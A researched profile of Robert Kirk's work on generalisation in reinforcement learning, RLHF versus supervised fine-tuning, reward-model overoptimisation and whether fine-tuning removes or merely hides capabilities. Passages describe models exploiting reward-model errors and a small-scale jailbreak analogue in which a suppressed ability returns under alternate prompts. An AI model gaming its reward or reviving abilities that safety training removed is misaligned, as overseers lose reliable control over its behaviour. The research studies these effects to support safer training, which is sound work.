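# Robert Kirk's research on generalisation and fine-tuning

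## 2020–2023: Defining generalisation in reinforcement learning

Robert Kirk is a machine-learning researcher who studies how well AI systems handle situations they did not encounter in training. He completed his doctorate in University College London's DARK Lab (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge), which studies agents in open-ended environments, where new situations keep arising and reliable rewards are scarce. His three most relevant papers are a survey of generalisation in reinforcement learning, a study of how training on human feedback changes language models, and an investigation with David Krueger's group of how fine-tuning affects a model's internals.

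Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette supervised Kirk's doctorate. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Kirk finished it in January 2025, and it covered generalisation in both language-model fine-tuning and reinforcement learning agents.

### Training, testing and fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over an episode, such as one game or one attempt at a task. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network.

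A policy that does well in training may have learned the task or quirks of its training cases. Researchers find out which by testing it on other cases. The training distribution is the source of the training cases, including how often each kind appears, and the test distribution is the equivalent for the test cases. A test is in-distribution if the two match and out-of-distribution if the test cases come from a different source or range. Generalisation means performance on cases the policy did not train on, in either kind of test.

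A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset, usually with smaller adjustments to its weights, to get the behaviour they want. Some fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, with the language model as the policy and its words as the actions, so questions about game-playing agents also apply to chatbots.

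Researchers in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, have long tested models on data held back from training. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly scored an agent in the same environment it had trained in, including on the standard benchmarks of the time, such as the Atari games and the MuJoCo simulated robots. High scores on these benchmarks hid a good deal of memorisation. Agents did badly when a level changed slightly, and often failed when only the random seed for the starting state changed.

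In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to turn this complaint into a defined problem. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand. The final version, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is about sixty pages long. Kirk led the work, developed the formalism and the classifications, and wrote the manuscript. Amy Zhang wrote parts of several sections, including material on the structural assumptions that could make generalisation feasible, and Rocktäschel and Grefenstette advised.

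### Contexts and the generalisation gap

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. This describes a single task, but generalisation only makes sense over a family of tasks. Kirk and colleagues therefore built on the contextual Markov decision process, an extension that other researchers had introduced in 2015 and reworked in 2021.

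The extra ingredient is the context: the seed, label or list of parameters that fixes one level or task within the family. In symbols the whole family is

M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c)).

Here S′ is the set of underlying states, A the set of actions, O the set of possible observations, R the reward function, T the transition probabilities and C the set of contexts. The function φ maps a state and a context to what the agent observes, p(s′|c) gives the probability of each starting state in context c, and p(c) gives the probability of drawing that context. The context must stay fixed during an episode but can change between episodes. Everything about a level except the available actions may depend on the context.

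Splitting the family into practice and exam is then simple. Pick a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, and restrict M to each in turn, rescaling p(c) so that the probabilities inside the chosen set add up to one. The agent may interact with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps. The aim is a policy π that maximises

J(π) = Return(π, test contexts),

where Return is the expected total reward per episode, averaged over the contexts in the set. Much of this had appeared in earlier work in pieces. Kirk and colleagues added a general treatment of different training and test distributions, a precise statement of which policies count, and the case where the learning algorithm can choose which training contexts to practise on.

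Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, is an example of this scheme. Each game is one family, and a seed determines each level, so the seed is the context. The standard protocol trains an agent for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels, then scores it on the full range of levels the game can generate. The scheme also applies outside games. For a system that learns to diagnose and treat patients, the patient is the context, and treating someone new is generalising to a new context.

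With the two sets in place one can subtract:

GenGap(π) = Return(π, training contexts) − Return(π, test contexts).

The generalisation gap is an agent's training performance minus its test performance, and it is easy to misread. Suppose one agent averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on new ones, a gap of 3. An agent that presses buttons at random might average 1 point on both, so its gap is zero even though it plays far worse. The gap is also misleading when the test levels are easier than the training levels, or when their rewards are on a different scale. If the training and test contexts are identical, as on the old benchmarks, the gap is zero by construction.

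Kirk and colleagues still see a use for the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. Benchmarks in reinforcement learning often look nothing like the tasks an algorithm will eventually be used for. An algorithm with a slightly lower test score and a much smaller gap may therefore be the safer choice for a new setting, because its performance is less likely to fall far below what its developers saw in training. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting test performance first, on a benchmark that matches the problem, and using the gap to break ties or where assurance matters more than the average score.

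### Which kind of new?

A single test score covers very different demands on an agent. The survey illustrates this best with a simulated world where friction and gravity can be adjusted. During training, one of the two varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1, so the agent never meets a level where both are below 1.

A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation: the setting lies within what the agent practised. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation: the agent has seen each value, but not the combination. At friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5, or at friction 0.2 and gravity 0.5, the test is extrapolation, because at least one value lies outside the range seen in training. (Kirk and colleagues also describe the middle case geometrically, as the region one gets by filling in the convex hull of the training set. That does not fit their own example.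 The hull here is a triangle, and the point 0.5, 0.5 falls outside it. The value-by-value definition is the one that works.)

The three kinds of generalisation differ in difficulty. An agent that has never seen friction and gravity vary together has had no chance to learn how they interact. Extrapolation is harder still, because nothing in ordinary training makes a policy behave correctly at values beyond those it was trained on. Difficulty also depends on the type of quantity. Numbers and sizes have an order that a network can extend, but new game modes and unfamiliar objects do not, and Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation to such unordered novelties as the hardest case.

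Kirk and colleagues listed 55 of the field's existing test environments and recorded what changes in each from one context to the next, to see what they could measure.

| What varies | Environments where it varies | Environments where nothing else varies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state (layouts, objects) | 42 (76%) | 9 |
| Observation (colours, camera angle) | 29 (53%) | 10 |
| Reward (the goal itself) | 20 (36%) | 0 |
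| Dynamics (the physics) | 19 (35%) | 1 |

This pattern reflects the effort involved, since rearranging objects or repainting a scene takes much less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Varying the reward is difficult for a different reason, because a single policy cannot succeed at many goals unless it is told which one applies. Yet Kirk and colleagues expected that future systems would take on many tasks and need to handle new goals. They saw early work that used pretrained language models to read instructions as one promising way to specify the goal.

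Of the 55 environments, 21 use procedural generation, where an algorithm builds each level from a random seed. Many of these also let the researcher set some factors directly, but Kirk and colleagues reserve their sharpest criticism for those that offer only the seed. They grant that seeds are often the only good way to produce so much variety. But a researcher who wants to know whether an agent copes with faster enemies cannot ask for levels that differ only in enemy speed; the only choice is how many seeds to train on. Such a benchmark can show that an agent fails on new levels, but not which change caused the failure. Finding out would mean labelling the generated levels afterwards or taking the generator apart, either of which would take considerable effort.

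Kirk and colleagues recommended letting the generator fill in the detail while the experimenter controls the important factors. Obstacle Tower, with generated layouts and adjustable visuals, and MiniHack, where a researcher can specify part of a level and let the generator complete it, already worked this way. Such controls let researchers report a separate score for each kind of novelty instead of a single average. Kirk and colleagues also wanted researchers to count contexts as well as training steps, because each new context outside a simulator, such as a new hospital or city, may be expensive to get.

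Procgen-style testing is still useful. In their view, all reinforcement learning research should at least hold out some seeds for testing. Doing so detects memorisation but little else.

### Methods, and what they assume

Kirk and colleagues grouped methods for improving generalisation by the problem they address. One group makes training more like testing. Data augmentation alters what the agent sees, for instance by recolouring the image. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings widely in the hope that the range will include real-world conditions, which is why it is popular in robotics. Other methods in this group generate new practice levels that are solvable and neither too easy nor too hard, or train more often on levels from which the agent can still learn.

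A second family of methods leaves the differences between training and testing in place and aims to keep them from hurting performance. If researchers know that colour is irrelevant to the task, they can remove it from the input. If they don't know in advance what is irrelevant, an algorithm can compare several training contexts and keep only the features that work in all of them. Regularisation pushes the network towards simpler solutions. Some policies have a memory and use the first moments of an episode to infer what kind of level they are in.

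The remaining family deals with difficulties peculiar to reinforcement learning. An agent's training data changes as the agent improves, because its actions affect what it sees next. Maximilian Igl and colleagues had found that networks trained on such shifting data learn features that generalise worse, even when their training scores are just as good, and that copying the policy into a fresh network helps. Kirk and colleagues thought problems of this kind deserved much more attention. Most of the field had borrowed its tools from supervised image recognition, so it had made most of its progress on visual changes. The survey explains what each method is for, but it cannot rank the methods because it includes no experiments comparing them directly.

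Kirk and colleagues also argue that nobody can improve generalisation in general. They call the goal "inherently underspecified" without further assumptions, by analogy with the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which state that no optimisation algorithm beats another when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Suppose two families of game levels have identical training sets, neither of which contains red doors. In the test levels, red doors lead to treasure in one family and to a pit in the other. An agent cannot tell the families apart from training, so whatever makes it better in one makes it worse in the other. Similarly, recolouring images during training helps if colour is noise but hurts if colour carries meaning.

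How much follows from this is debatable. Kirk and colleagues do not prove a theorem for their own setting, and they say "unlikely" rather than "impossible", which would require a proof. Some conceivable problems also occur more often than others in practice, so a method can help across many realistic tasks without contradicting any theorem. Even so, researchers who report better extrapolation should name the assumption that made it possible and the settings in which that assumption would hurt performance.

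The survey also gives a safety argument for caring about zero-shot performance rather than relying on agents to keep learning after deployment. Kirk and colleagues expect that in high-stakes uses, people will want to verify a model or inspect its workings before they rely on it, and that this will be expensive. A policy that works without further training needs these checks only once, while one that keeps learning may need them again after every update. Even an agent that will keep learning has to perform reasonably well from the start to be safe to deploy.

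The argument about cost is sound, but it gives no reason to think that an audit of a fixed policy will find what matters. A policy with memory can also change its behaviour within an episode while its weights stay the same. Kirk and colleagues accepted that good performance at the start may trade off against good learning later. As the natural next step beyond their own setting, they recommended more work on continual learning, where the agent adapts for as long as it runs.

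To keep the survey manageable, they left out mathematical theory of generalisation and multi-agent systems, where the novelty comes from unfamiliar opponents and team-mates. They also left out methods that use data from the test environment or train there, which excludes much of the research on fast adaptation. The survey includes adaptation only if it happens within a single episode.

### Causal confusion and scale

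In 2022 Kirk and Krueger applied the same concern to language models in a post on an AI alignment research forum. By then, many researchers expected that more data, computing power and larger networks would be nearly enough to produce very capable AI. Kirk and Krueger argued that this approach had a flaw that scale alone might not fix. Pretraining adjusts a model to minimise its average prediction error on a fixed dataset, and the model can lower that error by using any correlation in the data, including ones that do not reflect causation. They called the result causal confusion.

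Their example involves shorts and ice cream. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it is not, but the data don't include the weather. If it is sunny on 80% of the days when people in the training data wear shorts, the best prediction for someone in shorts is 77%. In a cloudier town, where the figure is 20%, the best prediction is 38%. Adding data from the cloudier town only shifts the model's average prediction. The model can make the right prediction for each town only if its input indicates which town the person is in. The problem is worse when the model acts instead of just predicting. Giving people shorts is unlikely to make them buy ice cream, and a system that acts on the world can quickly create situations in which its old correlations no longer hold.

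Readers raised several objections. One was that a model might learn causal reasoning from its training text, which is full of explanations of causality, from everyday remarks to academic papers, just as people learn most of their science by reading rather than by running experiments. The reply was that this was plausible, though the reasoning might not be robust. Another reader suggested that a deep network could infer the missing variable. Kirk answered that it could form the hypothesis, but could not tell from static data which hidden variable was right without labels for the different environments or data from interventions.

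The arithmetic of the example is correct, but the argument is weaker when the data reveal something about the hidden variable. Real text usually carries clues about where it came from, and each clue works as a partial label. A reader noted that this kind of training fails even when the data contain counterexamples to a false correlation. Kirk expected more data and compute to mostly solve that problem; his argument was about situations outside the training distribution. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning in interactive settings on top of pretraining, which is close to one of the fixes Kirk and Krueger had listed. The competence of today's agents therefore does not show what offline training could have achieved alone.

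They thought their case depended on four questions. The most important and most uncertain, in their view, was whether fine-tuning can correct the spurious correlations a model picked up in pretraining. A reader suggested that a confused model would fail at first and then learn better. Kirk replied that further training with the same kind of objective might only teach the model a new set of spurious correlations. Another reader cited research in which retraining only a network's last layer was enough to overcome spurious correlations, because the network had already learned the reliable features but was not using them. In such cases, fine-tuning only has to change which of the features the model already has determine its output.

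## 2023–2024: What training on human feedback does to generalisation and diversity

Kirk and Krueger had left open whether fine-tuning can repair what a model learns badly in pretraining. Kirk's next large study tested a narrower question: which kind of fine-tuning works best on inputs unlike the training data? *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared training on good examples with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI and Anthropic had used for ChatGPT and Claude. RLHF gave better outputs on unfamiliar inputs, but its outputs for any one input were far more alike. Kirk designed the study and ran most of the experiments. Ishita Mediratta helped run the RLHF training, and Roberta Raileanu and Grefenstette advised.

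### From examples to rewards

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect inputs paired with good outputs and train the model to imitate those outputs by predicting them piece by piece.

The next step is to train a reward model. People compare two outputs for the same input and mark the one they prefer. The reward model learns to give each output a single score for that input, with the preferred output scoring higher. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring output, and a lead of one point corresponds to about 73%.

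Reinforcement learning comes last. The SFT model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights in small steps to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model now learns from its own attempts instead of other people's examples. The reward for output y to input x is

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x)).

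RM(x, y) is the reward model's score. π_RL and π_SFT are the probabilities that the model in training and the original SFT model assign to each possible output. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities has moved from the second, and is zero if they match. The weight β, which Kirk and colleagues set to 0.05, controls how heavily that movement is penalised. Because the reward model is imperfect, a model that moves too far from the original can produce outputs that score well but that people would dislike, a problem called overoptimisation. The penalty is meant to prevent this.

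Comparing only SFT and RLHF cannot show whether a difference comes from the reward model or from the reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues therefore added best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 outputs and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. This uses the reward model without changing the SFT model's weights, but it takes a lot of compute because every answer requires 16 outputs.

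### The tests

The main experiments used LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues trained it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and about 64,000 human comparisons. They tested it on unseen Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used models that another group had trained and released as AlpacaFarm. The in-distribution test consisted of new instructions generated in the same way as the training set. They also used two out-of-distribution tests, in line with the survey's advice not to rely on a single score. The first, AlpacaEval, collects instructions from several public datasets. The second, Sequential Instructions, which they generated for the study, contains instructions that require several connected steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its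 outcome and discussing its significance.

For each input, OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the model's answer with a reference answer and chose the better one. A model's win rate was the share of comparisons it won, and its generalisation gap was the drop in win rate from familiar to unfamiliar inputs.

They measured diversity in three ways. The first counts the distinct sequences of one to five words or word pieces in a set of outputs, with a correction for length. The second uses Sentence-BERT, a network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and scores diversity as one minus the average similarity between outputs. The third uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to recognise whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and gives a higher score for more contradictions and fewer implications.

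Kirk and colleagues applied these measures to 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. Per-input diversity is the score for each set of 16, averaged over the 500 inputs. Across-input diversity is the score for a set of 500 outputs, one from each input. A model that always gives the same summary of a given post, but different summaries of different posts, has low per-input and high across-input diversity.

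### RLHF wins, but not always by generalising better

RLHF and best-of-16 both had higher win rates than SFT on every test set, and best-of-16 also beat RLHF in summarisation. Much of the improvement over SFT therefore seems to come from having a reward model, whether or not it is used for reinforcement learning.

RLHF has less of an advantage when the methods are compared by their generalisation gaps. In summarisation, all three methods lost about the same amount of performance from Reddit to news, and their gaps on AlpacaEval were also similar. RLHF's gap was clearly smaller only on the multi-step instructions.

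The reward model generalised well. Its choice of summary matched human preferences 75.8% of the time on Reddit and 71.6% on news, where human raters also agree less often. This is consistent with best-of-16 having the same gap as SFT, since the gap should have been larger if the reward model had also become much worse on news. Kirk and colleagues concluded that best-of-N is a good choice where judging an output is easier than producing one, as with avoiding toxic text.

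The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim for RLHF than its discussion does. In the abstract, Kirk and colleagues write that RLHF generalises better than SFT, "particularly as the distribution shift between train and test becomes larger". In the discussion, they call the results "mixed" once they allow for performance on familiar inputs, and describe RLHF as similar to SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts. The paper is inconsistent even about those shifts. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' outputs directly, RLHF's win rate over SFT rose by about 3.5% on AlpacaEval, which they treat in the results section as a sign of better generalisation. Their conference slides, which read "RLHF vs SFT? It depends!", are closer to the discussion.

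The claim about larger shifts depends on a single test set. Going from Reddit posts to news articles is also a big change, and RLHF had no advantage in the generalisation gap there. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) later compared the test inputs with the training prompts and found that the multi-step instructions differed mainly in difficulty, while AlpacaEval differed more in content. RLHF's advantage may therefore be on harder tasks rather than less familiar ones.

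Kirk and colleagues mention two possible reasons for an RLHF advantage but test neither. Yoav Goldberg suggested that SFT trains a model to give answers even when they conflict with what it learned in pretraining, while RLHF does not force it to. The other reason, from research on imitation learning, is that an imitator practises only on situations from its teacher's examples, while a model in reinforcement learning also practises on situations its own choices lead to.

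### How much variety disappears

The paper gives exact diversity scores for OPT, an older family of Meta models that Kirk and colleagues also trained to summarise. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| What the measure compares | Per-input, SFT | Per-input, RLHF | Across-input, SFT | Across-input, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
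| Meaning (Sentence-BERT) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic (NLI) | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Per-input diversity almost disappeared. LLaMA's also fell sharply in wording and meaning, though not in logic. The slides illustrate this with outputs that begin "Please help with", "Please help me" and "Please assist me".

The drop across inputs was much smaller, but it matters because of mode collapse, a hypothesis the pseudonymous writer janus discussed in 2022. It holds that RLHF may push a model towards one style or type of content whatever the input. Kirk and colleagues believed they were the first to demonstrate this effect across inputs rigorously. Best-of-16 did not lower LLaMA's across-input diversity in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone cannot explain the drop. But the evidence is thin, because the difference was small in LLaMA, and in OPT the difference in meaning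 shrank from 0.10 in the smallest model to nothing in the largest. There is no best-of-16 comparison for the much larger per-input loss, so its cause is less clear.

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients (β) from 0.01 to 1.0. Higher values reduced performance, as they expected, but also reduced per-input diversity, even though a stronger penalty holds the model closer to the more varied SFT model.

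That result is odd. In theory, the policy that maximises the reward is proportional to

π_SFT(y|x) · exp(RM(x, y)/β).

At β = 0.05, a one-point lead in score multiplies an output's odds relative to another output by e²⁰, or about 485 million. At β = 1, it multiplies them by 2.7. The formula therefore predicts a severe loss of variety at low β and a recovery at high β. Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues make the point about low β in the title of a paper cited in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026): reinforcement learning with a KL penalty "Is Designed to Mode Collapse". The predicted recovery did not appear, probably because of how PPO behaves in practice, but Kirk and colleagues did not find the cause.

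The penalty is usually meant to limit overoptimisation, and Kirk worked on another way to do that with Krueger's group at Cambridge. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, so that an output could not succeed by exploiting one model's errors. They used a much larger reward model, with seven billion parameters, in place of human judgement, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of its preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-N, ensembles improved the final score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO and noisy labels, ensembles needed a KL weight of only 0.01 to stop overoptimisation, while a single reward model needed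 0.2, which clearly reduced performance. These results show that ensembles help against errors that differ between reward models, but they cannot correct an error that all five share. Training five models also takes more compute than training one, though in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) a single model with three scoring heads did about as well as three separate models.

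### Is it really a tradeoff?

Kirk and colleagues describe an "inherent tension" between generalisation and diversity, but they suspect that better methods could improve both. The evidence for a general tradeoff is limited because the main models were small even for 2023 and the diversity results cover only summarisation. Early tests on the instruction-following models found no meaningful differences in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, did not work well on long answers.

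Variety also has little value in summarisation, as they acknowledge. Sixteen good summaries of one post should be similar, and some of the SFT model's variety may be mistakes. If a model writes 16 different stories and only three are good, a less varied model that writes ten good ones may be more useful. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) considers diversity and quality together for this kind of reason.

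To check whether GPT-4 was a fair judge, Kirk and colleagues compared its choices with human labels on existing pairs of summaries. The two matched 71.7% of the time on Reddit posts and 65.5% on news, about as often as people agreed with each other.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a small human check, in which two people compared each model's summary with the reference for 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. On news articles, GPT-4 gave RLHF a win rate of 24% and SFT 8%, while the human raters gave both 30%. This was the only direct human test of RLHF's advantage on unfamiliar inputs, and it found none, though 25 articles are too few to overturn the main result. For instruction following, the one task where RLHF clearly had the smaller generalisation gap, they relied on other researchers' validation of the judge.

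Kirk later helped examine such judges more closely in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often a judge prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. The study tested sets of three models on the AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent in this way on about 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, caused part of the inconsistency.

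These inconsistencies matter when researchers rank models by their win rates against one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each in turn as the opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. They recommended a round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers had a much larger effect, raising AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 95.0%.

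The 2023 study compared models' answers with fixed reference answers of this kind. Its direct comparisons of RLHF and SFT avoid that problem, but the preference for longer answers still affects them. RLHF models tend to write longer answers, and the study used AlpacaEval's standard prompts, which predate the length correction. Some of RLHF's lead in instruction following may therefore reflect length rather than quality.

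### The two findings in 2025 and 2026

Chu and colleagues later summarised the idea that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that they trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. SFT did well on familiar versions of the tasks and poorly on new ones, while reinforcement learning did well on both. Reinforcement learning still needed SFT first, to make the model's output format reliable. In *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), reinforcement learning also consistently beat SFT at legal translation.

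Later experiments have undermined the slogan. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), ordinary SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on new inputs when the training data were suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points to differences in how researchers ran the earlier comparisons. For example, Chu and colleagues did not give the SFT model long worked reasoning to imitate, and many other studies measured whether a model kept its old abilities rather than whether it gained new ones. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) again found that SFT can generalise as well as reinforcement learning with enough data from the right source.

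Much of this newer work trains models by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, so it does not directly test training on human preferences. The closest follow-up is by Janiak and colleagues, who reused LLaMA 7B and the same instruction tests. They describe SFT as the weakest method at staying factual on new inputs, but in their results PPO's factuality score fell further than SFT's from familiar instructions to AlpacaEval, by 18.8 percentage points compared with 13.5. PPO was much better at refusing harmful requests, but its training included safety data that the SFT model's did not.

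Reinforcement learning therefore has no general advantage over SFT on new inputs. Whether the model learns from its own outputs may matter more. Several studies reviewed in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* found that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point, and one linked this to training on the model's own outputs. On-policy distillation, a newer method, trains a model on its own outputs in an SFT-like procedure and also reduces forgetting. This fits the explanation from imitation learning that Kirk and colleagues mentioned in 2023.

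The finding that diversity falls has held up better. Janiak and colleagues found that PPO and most of the alternatives they tested also reduced variety of meaning in instruction following, where the 2023 measures had found no loss, although their combined diversity score differed little between methods. They suggest raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased variety without making answers less factual, though it made them less concise. But Kirk and colleagues had already measured diversity at 1.0, so this change cannot restore the variety they found missing.

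Changing the training is more promising. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* studies methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Making the preferred answers slightly less likely than usual improved both diversity and generalisation, but performance fell when their likelihood dropped too far. This is evidence against a strict tradeoff between the two, at least for these methods. Other researchers are adding diversity to the goal of reinforcement learning, as in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026).

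## 2023–2024: Whether fine-tuning removes what a model can do

Kirk's study of human feedback measured how fine-tuning changes a model's outputs, but not what happens inside the model. A model that stops giving some kind of answer may have lost the ability to produce it, or may still have that ability but no longer use it. The difference matters for safety because developers use fine-tuning to stop models from giving dangerous help, and an ability that is only hidden might come back with a little more training. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning deletes abilities, adds new ones or covers up old ones. In small models built for the purpose, fine-tuning mostly left old abilities in place and added a small change on top, which they call a wrapper.

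Samyak Jain, Kirk and Ekdeep Singh Lubana share first authorship. Lubana conceived the direction and developed the hypotheses, with input from Kirk. Jain led the experiments, and Kirk proposed and ran those on story-writing models. Krueger was the main senior adviser.

### Capabilities and wrappers

Jain and colleagues define a capability by what someone could read from a model's internals, whatever the model answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes lists of numbers to the next. An input x has two parts: x_i identifies the task, such as counting the letter a, and x_d is the data, such as the string to count in. The model M has capability C if, for every input whose x_i names that task, there is a layer l where

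Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).

Here f_C gives the correct answer, and Read_l is a linear readout, which computes weighted sums of the numbers at layer l. The definition applies only to a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in eight bits. Jain and colleagues do not expect capabilities in real models to be this perfect. The definition is lenient in one respect, because a readout can recover information that the model never uses.

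Fine-tuning can build on a capability by adding a step g, so that the model outputs g(f_C(x_d)). The capability is strongly relevant if this output is correct across the whole new task, and weakly relevant if it is correct on the fine-tuning examples but not across the task. With weakly relevant capabilities, Jain and colleagues could often trace the added step, called the wrapper, to a few components in the later half of the model.

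In their main example, a model that can count the letter a learns to count b from strings that always contain one more b than a. The string "cabbab" has two a's and three b's, so the model can get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. In "aacaab", which has four a's and one b, the same method gives five instead of one. Counting a is therefore weakly relevant to counting b, and "add one" is the wrapper. This is a controlled example of the causal confusion Kirk and Krueger described in 2022.

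The models learned the shortcut. After fine-tuning, one that had rarely counted b in pretraining scored 100% on strings with this pattern and 0% on strings without it. A model that had often counted b in pretraining avoided the shortcut when a fifth of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. But when every fine-tuning string followed it, that model's accuracy on strings without the pattern fell from 99.9% to 19.6%. A model that can do a task properly can still switch to a shortcut that works equally well on its training data.

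### Four ways of looking inside

Some of the models were made with Tracr, which compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers therefore know exactly how a compiled model counts. The others had about three million parameters and learned five counting and position-finding tasks from strings generated by an artificial grammar. For these models, Jain and colleagues varied the share of pretraining questions in each counting task that involved counting b, from 0.1% to 30%. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights.

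Pruning gave the most direct evidence of wrappers. Jain and colleagues set to zero the neurons whose removal was expected to most improve performance on the old task. In models with a weakly relevant capability and a low fine-tuning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and reduced accuracy at counting b. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a by more than 60%. Deletion teaches a model nothing new, so most of the mechanism for counting a must have remained after fine-tuning.

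Probing means training a linear readout on each layer's output. In most settings, probes could recover the number of a's about as well after fine-tuning as before. Attention maps show which positions in a text a transformer draws information from. Consistent with the probing results, the maps showed that the compiled models still attended to the a's after fine-tuning at a low learning rate.

The fourth tool, reverse fine-tuning, retrains the model on its old task at a lower learning rate than before to see how quickly the old behaviour returns. If counting b had been common in pretraining, the ability to count a came back within 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had been rare, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A baseline model that started out counting b and then learned to count a needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The reduction from 4,500 to 3,000 steps is modest,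 and it occurs in the weakly relevant case, where the evidence for wrappers is otherwise strongest.

Jain and colleagues ran two further experiments that more closely resembled safety training. In the first, they trained the model to give a wrong answer whenever it had to count a, and the ability still returned about as fast as after ordinary fine-tuning. The second imitated a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it not to do. The counting task had three names in pretraining, one for counting any of the letters and two only for counting a. After fine-tuning to count b under the general name, the model could no longer count a under that name. It could still count a perfectly under the other two names, provided that counting b had been common in pretraining.

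### The story-writing test

Kirk's experiments used language models with 91 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with an instruction that lists features such as dialogue or a plot twist. Kirk tried three ways to remove the models' ability to write twists. In filtering, he continued training them on stories without twists. In mix and match, he also relabelled stories with foreshadowing as having a twist. In randomisation, he instead added the twist instruction to stories without twists, which taught the models to ignore it.

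He then reversed the process by training each model on stories that all had twists. For comparison, a control model saw no stories with twists in pretraining and went through the same final training. A version of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to recognise twists with 92% accuracy, classified the stories the models wrote:

| Removal method | Learning rate for removal | Twists before reversal | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
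|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | Higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix and match | Higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | Lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and randomisation | Lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Filtering and mix and match | Lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control (no twists in pretraining) | None | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

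After 30 steps, the six models that could once write twists averaged 73%, against 31% for the control. Without the control, a quick recovery could just mean that twists are easy to learn.

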